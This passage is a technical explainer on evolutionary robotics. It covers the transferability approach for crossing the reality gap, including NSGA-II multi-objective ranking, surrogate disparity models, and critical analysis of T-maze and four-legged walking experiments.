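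That rule ignores how promising a controller is. It can choose one that makes the robot shuffle on the spot, as long as no earlier test showed quite the same behavior. Selection limits this waste by removing bad controllers, so later tests go to the kinds of behavior the search currently favors. For the same reason, Mouret and colleagues prefer testing during the search to doing all the tests beforehand, which would be simpler but would use them on behaviors that evolution soon abandons.

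The threshold also determines how many tests a run uses. With a single feature scaled from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.3, at most four tests are possible, for example at 0, 0.31, 0.62 and 0.93. With more features, many more are possible. A random starting population is varied, so many controllers qualify for testing early on. Tests become rarer once the population settles on behaviors similar to those the robot has already tried. An experimenter who can run exactly ten tests has to find a suitable threshold by trial and error in simulation.

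Other accounts from the same group describe different schedules:

| Account | Which controller runs on the robot | When |
|---|---|---|
| Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, journal paper | A random one among those beyond the diversity threshold | At most once per generation |
| Mouret and colleagues, four-legged robot | The one most different from the others | Every 20 generations, after a few initial tests |
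| Koos and colleagues, six-legged robot | A random one from the whole population | Every 40 generations |

A fixed schedule sets the number of tests in advance. For the six-legged robot, 1,000 generations gave 25 tests. Koos and colleagues chose the controllers at random to keep the update "simple and unbiased," and reported that other ways of choosing brought no significant improvement in preliminary experiments. This suggests that the selection rule may not matter much, at least with 25 tests and a different learning method. Mouret and colleagues wrote that their own version relied on "several arbitrary choices" and said the prediction method and the schedule of tests most needed further study.

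Combined with inverse distance weighting, the diversity threshold can also keep a misleading test result from being corrected. A real robot occasionally catches a foot on the floor. If this happens during a test, a gait that normally transfers well gets a high disparity. Inverse distance weighting then predicts that same value for the gait and values close to it for very similar gaits. The threshold prevents the search from retesting that gait or testing similar ones, so the false reading stays in the data until the search ends unless the experimenters choose to repeat the test.

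## Searching for high fitness and low mismatch together

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux make low predicted disparity an objective of the search, alongside simulated fitness, so that it affects which controllers reproduce. They add a third objective, diversity, which rewards controllers that behave unlike any the robot has tried so far. The search optimizes all three at once with NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*.

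### One generation

A generation begins with a set of new controllers and the parents they came from, 40 of each for the four-legged robot. It then runs as follows:

1. The simulator runs each new controller and records its fitness and its behavioral features.
2. The surrogate model predicts each controller's disparity from the robot tests made so far.
3. The algorithm computes each controller's diversity, which is its behavioral distance to the nearest controller that has run on the robot.
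4. If any controller's diversity exceeds the diversity threshold, the robot runs one such controller. The algorithm adds the measured disparity to its data and recalculates the predictions and diversities.
5. NSGA-II compares the parents and the new controllers on the three objectives and keeps the best 40.
6. The algorithm copies some of these 40 with random changes, and the copies start the next generation.

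Only the fourth step needs the robot, and most generations skip it.

Testing a controller on the robot changes the scores of controllers that have not changed. The tested controller's diversity drops to zero, similar controllers lose most of theirs, and the predicted disparity of every untested controller shifts. A parent that ranked well in one generation can lose its place in the next, so the algorithm has to rescore the parents as well as their offspring.

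How much the copies differ from their parents depends on the robot. The six-legged robot's controller has 24 parameters, each with five possible values. Koos and colleagues gave every parameter a 10% chance of moving up or down, so a typical copy differs from its parent in two or three parameters. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible controllers, and a run simulates roughly 100,000 of them.

### What the three objectives are for

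Simulated fitness keeps the search on task, and predicted disparity keeps it away from behaviors that the simulator gets wrong. Diversity is a third objective that only serves the other two. Without some pressure toward diversity, an evolutionary population tends to fill up with near-copies of its first good controller, and the search stops exploring. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux measure diversity relative to the controllers already tested, so it also supplies candidates whose robot tests would add information. They ran the search with and without this objective to measure its effect.

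The group's other versions treat diversity differently. For the six-legged robot, Koos and colleagues measured the average distance between a controller's parameters and those of the rest of the population, which doesn't depend on robot tests. They reported that behavioral measures gave similar results in preliminary experiments. In their short introduction to the approach, Mouret and colleagues list only fitness and transferability as objectives.

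Cully and Mouret (2016) changed the objectives more thoroughly in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* to find several hundred gaits in a single run, each taking a six-legged robot to a different spot. Their search rewards gaits that end up somewhere new. It ranks each gait's quality and predicted transferability only against gaits that end up nearby, so a gait that turns sharply left doesn't compete with one that walks straight ahead.

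### How NSGA-II ranks controllers

One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of controllers that no other controller dominates. The table shows five invented controllers for a walking robot. Higher values are better for distance and diversity, and lower values are better for disparity.

| Controller | Simulated distance | Predicted disparity | Diversity | On the front for distance and disparity |
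|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaper | 150 cm | 9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fast walker | 120 cm | 0.45 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Steady walker | 105 cm | 0.2 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Shuffler | 40 cm | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Crawler | 60 cm | 1.5 | 0.4 | No |

The leaper covers 150 cm by bouncing off the simulated floor in a way no real robot could. Its predicted disparity is 9 because similar gaits did poorly in earlier tests. It is still on the Pareto front because no other controller covers as much distance.

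NSGA-II sorts the whole population into successive fronts. For each controller, it counts how many others dominate it and lists the ones it dominates. Controllers with a count of zero form the first front. For each member of that front, the algorithm subtracts one from the count of every controller on its list. Those whose count drops to zero form the second front, and so on. On distance and disparity alone, both walkers dominate the crawler, so its count is two and it is in the second front. When diversity is added as an objective, neither walker dominates the crawler, because both are more similar to gaits that the robot has already tried. The crawler moves up to the first front, which gives the experimenters a chance to check its predicted disparity.

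Parents and offspring are sorted together, so a good controller isn't lost just because all its offspring are worse. With 40 of each, the algorithm has to fill 40 places from 80 candidates. If the first three fronts contain 25, 10 and 12 controllers, it takes all of the first two and needs five more from the third. It chooses those five by crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds a controller on its front. For each objective, Deb and colleagues divide the gap between the controller's two neighbors by the objective's full range, then add up the results. The controllers with the highest and lowest values on any objective get an infinite crowding distance, so they are chosen first. To choose parents, the algorithm draws two controllers at random and picks the one from the better front, or the less crowded one if both are on the same front.

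Suppose, leaving diversity out again, that NSGA-II can keep only three of the four controllers on the front. The leaper and the shuffler stay because they are at the extremes. The fast walker's neighbors are the steady walker and the leaper, which differ by 45 cm out of a range of 110 cm and by 8.8 out of a disparity range of 8.9, so its crowding distance is 0.41 + 0.99 = 1.40. The steady walker's is only 0.73 + 0.04 = 0.77, so NSGA-II drops it, losing one of the two useful gaits, and keeps the leaper, which is useless. The leaper's disparity is so large that the differences among the other three controllers on that objective are tiny by comparison. A population of 40 would not lose its good gaits this easily, but it would still give some of its places to leapers.

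That is reasonable for an algorithm meant to show the full range of options to choose from. Robot tests can't remove the leaper either. They might raise its disparity from 9 to 112, but it would still have the greatest simulated distance. Only another gait that travels at least as far in simulation can dominate it, and that gait will probably be a leaper too.

Koos and colleagues found a drawback of searching for both together when their six-legged robot had lost a hind leg. Simulated fitness and transferability conflicted sharply, because fast gaits from the simulation of the intact robot were often unstable without that leg. The population covered a wide range of compromises between the two, and the algorithm picked controllers for testing at random, so many tests went to gaits with high simulated fitness and little chance of working on the damaged robot. About half of the 25 tests made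 the robot tip over. The implementation ignored those tests, so they added no data to the surrogate model.

### When to stop and which controller to keep

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux separate tasks in which success is recognizable from tasks in which more fitness is always better. For example, a robot in a T-shaped maze either reaches the correct arm or doesn't. Testing a controller on the real robot supplies data for the search, but it can also show that the controller solves the task, so the search can stop at the first success. The number of tests it took is then a measure of how good the method is. However, a single success is weak evidence that the robot would succeed again, especially if its starting position or sensor readings vary between attempts.

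A robot that has to walk as far as it can has no target distance to reach, so the search runs for a set number of generations. It ends with a front of controllers, most of which have never run on the robot. The final choice among them depends only on fitness and predicted disparity, not on diversity. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux first discard every controller whose predicted disparity exceeds a fixed threshold. From the rest, they take the controller nearest the ideal point, an imaginary controller that combines the best fitness with the lowest disparity. If every controller exceeds the threshold, they take the one with the lowest predicted disparity.

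A threshold of 0.5 eliminates the leaper. The two walkers and the shuffler remain, and the ideal point is 120 cm with a disparity of 0.1. If both objectives are scaled from 0 to 1 over these three controllers, the fast walker and the shuffler are each at a distance of 1 from the ideal point, because each is best on one objective and worst on the other. The steady walker wins with a distance of 0.34. Without this scaling, the result would depend on the unit of fitness. The steady walker would still win in metres, but the fast walker would win in centimetres, because the 15 cm between the two walkers would outweigh their difference in disparity.

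Mouret and colleagues describe a simpler rule, which is to take the controller with the highest simulated fitness among those that pass the threshold. In the example, that is the fast walker. This rule gives up less distance, but it relies entirely on the threshold to exclude controllers that work only in simulation. With a threshold of 10, it would pick the leaper, whereas the ideal-point rule, applied to all four controllers on the front, would still pick the fast walker, because the leaper is as far as possible from the ideal on disparity. A threshold of 0.05 is too strict for any controller to pass, so Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's fallback yields the shuffler, which covers 40 cm.

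Whichever rule the experimenters use, they may select a controller because of a bad prediction. To guard against this on the six-legged robot, Koos and colleagues run the selected controller on the robot, compare it with all the controllers the robot tried during the search, and keep the one that performed best. If the selected controller fails, they still have the best gait from the earlier tests.

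### Penalties and constraints

A more familiar way to combine two goals is to subtract one from the other. Each controller's score would be

score = F − w × D̂

where F is the simulated fitness, D̂ the predicted disparity, and w a weight that states how many centimetres of distance one unit of disparity is worth. Any ordinary evolutionary algorithm could maximize this score, with no need for fronts or crowding distances.

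For the five controllers in the example, the leaper wins if w is below about 3.5, the fast walker from there up to 60, the steady walker from 60 to 650, and the shuffler beyond that. These ranges are wide, but the experimenters have to fix the weight before the search, when they don't know how large the disparities will be, and the disparity formula has no upper limit. If the leaper's predicted disparity, based on the tests so far, is 1 instead of 9, the weight has to exceed about 55 to keep the leaper from winning. A weight that works late in the run can be far too weak early on, when selection determines which kinds of gait are developed further.

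Srinivas and Deb (1994), who developed the predecessor of NSGA-II, observed that the solution a weighted score produces depends largely on the weights. To find other compromises, the experimenters would have to repeat the search with other weights. They could reuse the old robot tests, but those would cover mainly the gaits that scored well under the old weight. Some compromises would never get the highest score, whatever the weight. For example, a gait that covers 70 cm with a predicted disparity of 0.15 would belong on the Pareto front, between the steady walker and the shuffler, but it would outscore the steady walker only if w were above 700 and the shuffler only if w were below 600.

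Koos and colleagues cite as an advantage that searching for a front requires no weights to be tuned. A front is worth searching for only if fitness and transferability conflict, which Mouret and colleagues expect them to do. Otherwise, the front would shrink to a single controller, which a search on fitness alone would find.

Constraints avoid the tuning problem that weights have. A constraint requires disparity to stay below a limit, and within that limit only fitness matters. Deb and colleagues built a method for this into NSGA-II that needs no weight. It ranks controllers that meet the constraint above those that violate it. Violators are ranked by the size of their violation, smallest first, and controllers that meet the constraint are compared on the objectives as usual. With a limit of 0.5, the two walkers and the shuffler would come first, then the crawler, and the leaper last. The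 population would soon contain no leapers, so none would be tested on the robot. The limit does not add another parameter to choose, because the final selection already needs a disparity threshold.

Mouret and colleagues concede that they are "essentially optimizing the fitness under the constraint of the transferability" and that other algorithms for constrained optimization could also work. They describe multi-objective search as a recognized way to apply a soft constraint, which influences the search without excluding any candidate solution.

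A soft constraint has some value here because the disparities are only predictions. After a single robot test, every controller has the same predicted disparity. If that test gave 5, all of them violate a limit of 0.5, and if it gave 0.2, all of them meet it, including those that leap. After three or four tests, a hard limit can eliminate a whole family of gaits because of a poor prediction, and no later test will correct the mistake. Under multi-objective search, a fast gait that is wrongly predicted to transfer poorly stays in the population and may be tested on the robot. The drawback is that some tests go to gaits that do transfer poorly, as happened with the six-legged robot.

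The experimenters can also set the disparity threshold after the search, when they can see the whole front. If accepting a predicted disparity of 0.45 instead of 0.2 gains another 15 cm, they can move the threshold without a new simulation or robot test. This helps most with the path-based disparities of the wheeled and four-legged robots, whose units are hard to interpret in advance. For the six-legged robot, disparity is a distance, so a limit of 10 cm makes sense before the search starts.

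## A wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze

The simpler of the journal paper's two experiments uses an e-puck, a two-wheeled teaching robot about 7 cm across. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux had it drive along the stem of a T-shaped maze and turn left or right at the junction, depending on a pattern it had seen earlier. They ran the search ten times with each method and counted how often the real robot turned the correct way.

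### The task and the simulator

The robot needs a memory because it has to act on the pattern some time after seeing it. Jakobi had evolved controllers for a similar task on the Khepera robot, which drove past a light on one side of the corridor and had to turn to that side at the junction. A neural network can store such a signal in the activity of its neurons or in the robot's position, for instance by steering close to the left wall after a signal on the left and following that wall around the corner. A controller that relies on position works only if the real robot stays on course about as well as the simulated one.

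The e-puck's controller is a neural network with 35 parameters. Each run had a population of 200 and lasted up to 1,000 generations, so it simulated up to 200,000 controllers. The same search on hardware would take up to 67 days at 29 seconds per evaluation, the time Floreano and Mondada needed with the Khepera.

The simple simulator leaves out slippage, so each wheel always carries the robot exactly as far as it turns. On a real e-puck, whose wheels are about 5 cm apart, even a little slippage can matter. If one wheel loses 1% of its travel to slipping, then after a metre it is 1 cm behind the other, and the robot has turned by roughly 11 degrees and is some 10 cm to the side of its simulated position. A controller that keeps checking its distance from the walls can correct this drift, but the drift never happens in the simulator, so evolution does not select for the ability to correct it.

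### Results in simulation and on the robot

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux compared the transferability approach with two other methods. The simulation-only baseline evolves controllers for simulated fitness and then runs the best one on the robot. The other method was inspired by Jakobi's use of noise. Fitness is in millimetres.

| Method | Simulated fitness | Real fitness | Real as a share of simulated | Successful runs |
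|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only baseline | 1,696 | 832 | 49% | 3 of 10 |
| Noise-based method | 1,383 | 1,054 | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| Transferability approach | 1,644 | 1,645 | 100% | 10 of 10 |

The baseline has the highest simulated fitness and the lowest real fitness. Noise lowered simulated fitness by 18% and raised real fitness by 27%, but it did not produce more successes. The robot probably got further on average without choosing the correct arm more often, though ten runs per method are too few to detect a modest difference in success rates.

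The gap between three successes and ten is harder to explain by luck. If the baseline and the transferability approach were equally likely to succeed, and 13 of their 20 runs succeeded, all ten runs of the transferability approach would succeed only about once in 650 cases.

The transferability approach's simulated fitness was only 52 mm, or 3%, lower than the baseline's. This difference is consistent with a mild conflict between fitness and transferability in this maze, but it may be due as much to a shorter search. The search could stop as soon as a controller succeeded on the robot, which would leave less time to raise simulated fitness.

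Work on robot swarms suggests that neural controllers for the e-puck have the same weakness. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) compares two design methods in simulation and on real robots. EvoStick evolves neural networks, and Chocolate assembles controllers from ready-made modules. According to that paper, EvoStick is known to perform better in simulation by overfitting to the simulated e-puck, adapting to details of the model that the real robot doesn't share. Chocolate's controllers kept working satisfactorily on real robots.

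In the same paper, EvoStick's controllers crossed the reality gap better on the Mercator robot than on the e-puck, the robot it was designed for. According to the paper, this is because the gap depends on the robot as well as on the method. A simulation-only baseline could therefore have done much better or much worse on another small wheeled robot in the same maze, which is a reason not to read much into the figure of 49%.

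### Letting the robot judge performance

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux also compare their approach with three methods that use robot tests to measure performance rather than disparity. Local search starts from a controller that already performs well, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the result is better. The second method runs evolution directly on the robot, testing every candidate there. The third fits a surrogate model to the real fitness of a few tested controllers and evolves the population using the model's predictions.

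All three are at a disadvantage when robot tests are limited. Evolution with a population of 200 needs 200 robot runs to score its random starting population, and Floreano and Mondada's Khepera needed about 4,000 evaluations to get close to the optimum on an easier task. Local search needs fewer runs, but trying one step up and one step down on each of the 35 parameters takes 70. Its result also depends on the starting controller. If that controller works only when the robot never slips, small changes to it may all share that flaw.

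The task creates a different problem for the fitness surrogate. Until the robot has reached the correct arm at least once, the surrogate has only failures to learn from, and inverse distance weighting can't predict a success from those. A model of disparity can learn from failures, because a robot that drives into the wrong arm as the simulator predicted still counts as a good match.

With only a handful of robot tests, the comparison shows how efficiently each method uses the robot but little about how good its controllers could eventually become. The three methods are free of the simulator's errors in the end, because the robot itself supplies the scores, and someone who could run thousands of tests on the robot might well prefer them.

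### Robust in simulation, unreliable on the robot

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux then ran the evolved controllers in 180 variations of the simulation. Controllers from the noise-based method solved 83% of the variations, and those from the transferability approach solved 19%. But on the real robot, the noise-based method succeeded three times out of ten and the transferability approach succeeded all ten times.

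Jakobi argued that a controller has to tolerate the differences between a simulator's model and the real thing, and he evolved such controllers by varying the simulation at random. A controller that copes with 150 versions of the maze should also cope with the real one, provided that reality differs from the simulation only in the ways that the experimenter varied. A controller can cope with every starting position and still fail when a wheel slips, because none of the variations included slipping.

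Experiments by Pinville and colleagues show how narrow this kind of robustness can be. In each trial, their simulated robot had to find four balls in an arena and carry them to a basket. One method they tried follows Jakobi's principle and scores controllers on a new random selection of contexts in every generation. Its best controllers collected a median of 2.13 balls in the set of contexts from which the selections were drawn. In new contexts in the same simulator, with a slightly larger arena and different starting points, the median fell to 0.74.

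An older paper, *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, recommends matching the noise of the real world as closely as possible and, where a perfect match is out of reach, using too much rather than too little, because learning algorithms exploit regularities that exist only in the simulator. The e-puck results partly support this advice, since noise narrowed the gap between simulated and real fitness. But getting the amount right doesn't help if the noise is in the wrong place, as it was here, and seven runs in ten ended without a working controller.

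The 19% is a weakness of the transferability approach. Nothing in its objectives rewards a controller for coping with variation, so the search can settle on one that works only from a single starting point in a single maze. Such a controller would not suit a robot that has to deliver things in a building. The varied simulations don't show how these controllers would do in varied real mazes, since the simulator may be accurate for the original run and inaccurate for the others. It would be surprising, though, if they did much better there than in simulation.

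Searching for robustness as well seems the obvious remedy, and Pinville and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the transferability papers, had already built a tool for this. They kept the surrogate model and the three objectives but replaced the robot tests with slow simulations. Every controller runs in a single simulated context. Once per generation, one controller runs in all 180 contexts of a validation set, and a model based on inverse distance weighting uses those results to estimate how many contexts the other controllers would solve.

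In a simulated T-maze with a harder memory rule, the robot saw two letters in succession and had to turn left if they were A and then X, and right after any other pair. Evolution on fitness in one context produced controllers that solved a median of 3 of the 180 contexts. The median was 153 with Jakobi's principle and 170 with the surrogate model. The experiments took place entirely in simulation, so they leave open whether a search with both a robustness and a transferability objective would find controllers that are good at both. Such a search would also have to balance four objectives, and controllers dominate one another less often as objectives are added.

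### Whether the noise-based method got a fair trial

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux acknowledge that they could not fully reconstruct Jakobi's method, which is important because Jakobi reported success on almost the same task. He ran one typical network evolved in his simulation on a real Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, with the light on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the rest. The robot turned the correct way every time.

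In the e-puck experiment, three of ten searches ended in a working controller. Jakobi's 60 successes can't be compared with that rate because they all came from one controller. They show how reliable that controller was, but not what share of his evolutionary runs would have transferred. Still, a method that could not work in T-mazes would not have produced such a reliable controller.

In Jakobi's method, the experimenter first picks a base set, a small number of interactions between robot and environment that are enough for the task. For the maze, Jakobi chose how the robot moves when its motors run, how its distance sensors respond to a straight wall, and how its light sensors respond to a bright light. The method varies everything else in the simulation strongly from one trial to the next. It also varies the base set slightly, so that controllers evolve to tolerate errors in how it is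 modelled.

Jakobi simulated the T-maze as two separate straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program turned it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second, facing a wall. This left a wall behind the robot where a real junction has an opening. Jakobi therefore randomized the sensor readings from that wall, making them sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes constantly changing. To account for inaccurate movement, at the start of each trial he added a random error of up to 1 cm per second to the wheel speeds, which had a maximum of 8 cm per second. The simulated robot then drove in a curve when it should have gone straight, and only controllers that corrected for this did well.

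An error of this kind affects the robot's path much as a slipping wheel does. Someone who knows that the e-puck's simulator ignores slippage could add such an error there too, and the noise-based method might then do far better than three in ten. But the need for this kind of knowledge also makes the method hard to copy. Jakobi wrote that the hardest part is identifying which aspects of a simulation have no basis in reality, because they can be subtle. Two competent people could follow his instructions for the same robot and end up with different simulations. A fair conclusion is that the transferability approach beat one reasonable version of the noise-based method, built by people who had not invented it and were promoting a rival method.

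Too little computing may also have handicapped the noise method. Jakobi scored each controller on ten trials and re-scored both parents every time they produced offspring, which comes to about three million simulated trials over roughly 1,000 generations. In the letter maze of Pinville and colleagues, the method based on his principle reached a good level in 12 of 20 runs, and those runs took a median of 1.21 million evaluations, each testing one controller in one context. The e-puck search allowed up to 200,000 controllers per run. If each had only one or two trials, the noise method had a fraction of the computing it seems to need.

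The robustness result is evidence against this explanation. Pinville and colleagues counted a run as successful once its best controller solved at least 150 of 180 contexts, or 83%. The e-puck controllers evolved with noise also reached 83% on their own 180 variations. The two mazes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the controllers had already gained most of the robustness that evolving with noise could give them. More computing would probably have improved them in the varied simulations, but not necessarily on the robot. The choice of what to vary seems to be the more serious problem.

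### One try against several

The comparison with the simulation-only baseline is also flawed because the transferability approach can test several controllers on the robot before its first success, while the baseline gets only one test per run. Part of the difference between three and ten successes may therefore come from the number of attempts.

If each try succeeds with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

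| Tries on the robot per run | Chance of at least one success | Chance that ten runs in ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | almost zero |
| 5 | 83% | 16% |
| 6 | 88% | 29% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% |

With five or six tries, a baseline that simply restarts would be expected to succeed in eight or nine runs out of ten. It would need 3.3 robot tests on average to reach its first success. The 30% success rate behind these estimates comes from only ten runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Five tries would almost never fail if the true rate were 65%, but at 7% they would succeed only 30% of the time, and the first success would take about 15 tests on average.

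Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The tries are independent if each comes from a new evolutionary run with a new random starting population, but not if the experimenters save time by testing the five best controllers from one final population. Those controllers are often near-copies of one another and would tend to fail together.

Five new runs could require simulating up to a million controllers, and six up to 1.2 million, compared with at most 200,000 for one run of the transferability approach. With a simulator this simple, the extra computing time is small. Jakobi's three million trials took about four hours on a 1990s workstation. Restarting is therefore a serious alternative for a maze in a two-dimensional simulator, and it needs no behavioral features, surrogate model or diversity threshold. The extra computing time grows quickly with simulators that take minutes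 per run.

Stopping at the first success also affects the real fitness in the table. The baseline's 832 mm includes the seven runs in which the robot failed, while the figure for the transferability approach comes from controllers that had just passed the test. Some of them may have passed by luck, and a second attempt would on average go slightly worse. The close match between 1,644 and 1,645 mm is partly due to this selection. It would be fairer to run each final controller several more times, as Jakobi did with his.

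Restarting makes no use of earlier failures. If the first five controllers all rely on wheels that never slip, the sixth run is just as likely to produce another one like them. The transferability approach would by then predict a high disparity for that kind of driving and steer the population toward other behaviors. This advantage grows as working controllers become rarer. If only one evolved controller in a hundred worked on the robot, restarting would need a hundred tests on average. In the maze, three in ten worked, so the task was too easy to show how much learning from failures can help.

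## A four-legged walking robot

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux also tested the method on a four-legged robot, which had to walk as far as it could in ten seconds. They first published this experiment in a 2010 conference paper, *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers*, and extended it for the 2013 journal article.

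### A gait with two parameters

The team built the robot from a Bioloid kit, a construction set made by the company Robotis. Each leg has an upper and a lower motor, which makes eight controlled joints. Every motor follows a sine wave, and the same two parameters, p₁ and p₂, shape all eight waves. Mouret and colleagues give the formula for the target angle of motor i at time t. With their 5π/12 converted to degrees, it is

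α(i, t) = 75° × dir(i) × p₁ − 75° × p₂ × sin(2πt − φ(i))

The first term sets the posture, the angle around which the motor swings. dir(i) is 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, so diagonally opposite legs share a posture and the two pairs lean in opposite directions. The second term is the swing, which repeats once a second. The phase φ(i) is zero for the upper motors and a quarter of a cycle for the lower ones, so each lower motor repeats the upper motor's movement a quarter of a second later.

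For example, with p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.5, the motors of the front-right leg swing 37.5 degrees to either side of +30 degrees, and those of the front-left leg swing equally far around −30 degrees. No motor may turn more than 75 degrees in either direction. In half of all possible controllers, p₁ and p₂ add up to more than 1, so the wave goes past this limit and the motor stays at the limit for part of each cycle.

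The formula contains no sensor readings, so the robot receives the same commands whether its feet grip or slide. Unlike the maze robot, which could steer by the walls, it cannot correct its errors.

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux simulated the walker in Bullet, a physics engine for rigid bodies. Like other simulators of legged robots, it handles slippage and contact between legs and ground poorly. They evolved a population of 40 controllers for 100 generations, simulating about 4,000 controllers per run, and repeated the search ten times.

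### Simulated and real distances

The table shows the average distances for the simulation-only baseline, the same baseline with an added diversity objective, and the transferability approach. The last row gives the transferability approach's best single result.

| Method | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robot | Real as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only baseline | 1,294 mm | 411 mm | 32% |
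| Baseline plus diversity | 1,379 mm | 385 mm | 28% |
| Transferability approach, average | 906 mm | 848 mm | 94% |
| Transferability approach, best trade-off | 1,132 mm | 1,099 mm | 97% |

On average, the transferability approach doubled the distance the real robot walked, although its controllers covered 30% less ground in simulation. Its average real distance was 58 mm shorter than its average simulated distance, compared with 883 mm for the baseline. These are differences between averages, however, so they could be small even if some controllers walked much farther than in simulation and others much less far.

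The baseline's average of 411 mm combines very different outcomes, since three of its ten controllers transferred and seven did not. Mouret and colleagues report a standard deviation of 425 mm for its real distances, which is larger than the average, compared with 55 mm for its simulated distances. If the three good controllers all walked the same distance, and the seven bad ones did too, the good ones would have walked about 1,030 mm and the bad ones about 150 mm. The actual distances surely varied within each group. But because distances can't be negative, at least one must be over 800 mm for the ten to have this average and standard deviation.

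The baseline's best controller was therefore probably about as good as the best one from the transferability approach. But the transferability approach produced a working gait more reliably.

This makes restarting a serious alternative, as it was in the maze. The ten baseline runs needed ten robot tests in total, about as many as one run of the transferability approach. Keeping the best of those ten controllers would give a gait of more than 800 mm, and probably about a metre, while runs of the transferability approach averaged 848 mm. Restarting takes ten times as much simulation. If the simulator runs no faster than real time, the extra 36,000 simulated walks take 100 hours on one processor core, though many cores can share the work. Restarting can also fail. If three in ten controllers transfer, about 3% of batches of ten will contain no working gait.

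Mouret and colleagues say that controllers covering more than 900 mm walk about as well as hand-tuned ones. By that standard, the transferability approach's average result was slightly worse than hand tuning, and its best result was better. Hand tuning also requires tests on the robot, though, and the person doing it has to understand the gait.

### Mapping every controller

Because the controller has only two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could plot the distance the robot covers as a landscape over all parameter values. They ran 5,500 tests on the real robot and interpolated the rest, then did the same with 5,500 runs in simulation. To their knowledge, nobody had been able to see such a landscape for a real robot and its simulation before.

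The real tests took more than 15 hours of walking, not counting the time to return the robot to its starting point. If the tests were spread evenly over the square, neighbouring points would differ by only about one degree in posture or swing.

The simulated landscape has four main peaks, while the real one has a single peak. Both contain a large area where the robot covers little distance. The areas where it travels far overlap only in a small zone on one of the simulated peaks. In the top left corner of the map, controllers perform very well in simulation but very badly on the robot, so a search that ends there results in a large reality gap.

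The small overlap nevertheless makes the transferability approach possible, because without it the search could have found only gaits that are poor or that fail to transfer. The overlap contains many controllers that cover more than 900 mm in both landscapes, and when Mouret and colleagues compared these gaits by eye, the simulated and real movements matched well. The method's assumption that the simulator is accurate for some good controllers therefore holds for this robot.

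The map also shows that the evolutionary search was not especially effective. The best simulated distance on the map is about 1,500 mm, but the baseline averaged 1,294 mm after simulating 4,000 controllers and reached only 1,379 mm with the diversity objective. Scanning the square with 5,500 simulated runs took a similar amount of computing and found a better gait. An evolutionary algorithm is more useful when there are too many parameters to scan.

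### What the transferability approach gave up

The best real distance on the map is also about 1,500 mm. The transferability approach averaged 848 mm, 57% of that distance, and its best result was 1,099 mm, or 73%. Mouret and colleagues state that the approach found neither the simulated nor the real optimum.

The shortfall has at least two causes. The best run found a gait that transfers well and covers about 1,100 mm. The average run fell roughly 250 mm short of that, and this part of the loss arose because the search missed the better gait or the predictions steered it elsewhere. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux examined the quality of the predictions separately, in a simulated copy of the experiment.

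The other 400 mm may be lost because the search keeps only gaits that the simulator models accurately. If the simulator underestimates how far the best real gait travels, that gait's short simulated distance and high disparity both count against it in the search. But some of the loss may have another cause, since a longer search might have found transferable gaits that go farther than 1,100 mm.

The figure of 1,500 mm for the real robot may also be somewhat too high. The highest of 5,500 noisy measurements is likely to overstate how far its controller usually walks, so a second test would probably give a shorter distance. Interpolation may reduce this effect.

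### Searching on the robot itself

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux also compared their approach with the same three kinds of robot-based method as in the maze. Mouret and colleagues report that local search took ten steps on the robot, starting from a controller evolved in simulation, and that evolution on the robot used a population of 4 over 5 generations, or 20 robot tests. They describe two versions of the surrogate model of fitness, one using inverse distance weighting and the other Kriging.

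Local search significantly improved the controllers from simulation, but they remained much worse than those from the transferability approach. Both surrogate models did better than the simulation-only baseline, but not significantly better than evolution on the robot. Of all the methods, the transferability approach produced the controllers that walked farthest on the real robot, on average.

There is only weak statistical evidence that the transferability approach outperforms the robot-based methods, which use the same few tests to measure performance. The journal paper reports p < 0.1, meaning that if the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in up to one comparison in ten. Researchers usually require one in twenty. The evidence that the approach outperforms simulation alone is stronger.

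Local search probably gained so little because a controller from the top left corner of the map starts in an area where the real robot barely moves. Small changes to its parameters would make little difference, and with noisy measurements, ten steps would give little information about the direction of the real peak.

Evolution on the robot has a different difficulty because it begins with only four random controllers. If the real peak covers a tenth of the square, all four would miss it about two times in three, and evolution would then have to find it through random changes in the remaining 16 tests. With 200 tests, evolution on the robot would probably do much better, since the real landscape has only one important peak and few others to get stuck on.

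Two hundred tests of ten seconds each add up to little more than half an hour of walking. Mouret and colleagues defend their budget of about ten tests as realistic for experiments that are not automated, and it may be. But they ran 5,500 tests to draw the map, so they could have allowed more than ten on this robot. The results don't show that someone with this robot, two parameters to tune and an afternoon for testing should prefer the transferability approach to a direct search.

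### Do high fitness and transferability conflict?

The walking experiment also tests the idea from the 2010 paper that the reality gap comes mainly from a conflict between simulated fitness and transferability.

The transferability approach also rewards diversity, so its advantage might have come from better exploration rather than predicted disparity. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux therefore added a diversity objective to the baseline. Better exploration increased the baseline's simulated distance from 1,294 to 1,379 mm but did not help the real robot, whose distance fell slightly, from 411 to 385 mm.

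These numbers don't show that diversity made the real robot worse. The difference is only 26 mm, and with ten runs and a standard deviation of 425 mm, the baseline's average alone has a standard error of about 134 mm. The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from exploration than for any harm.

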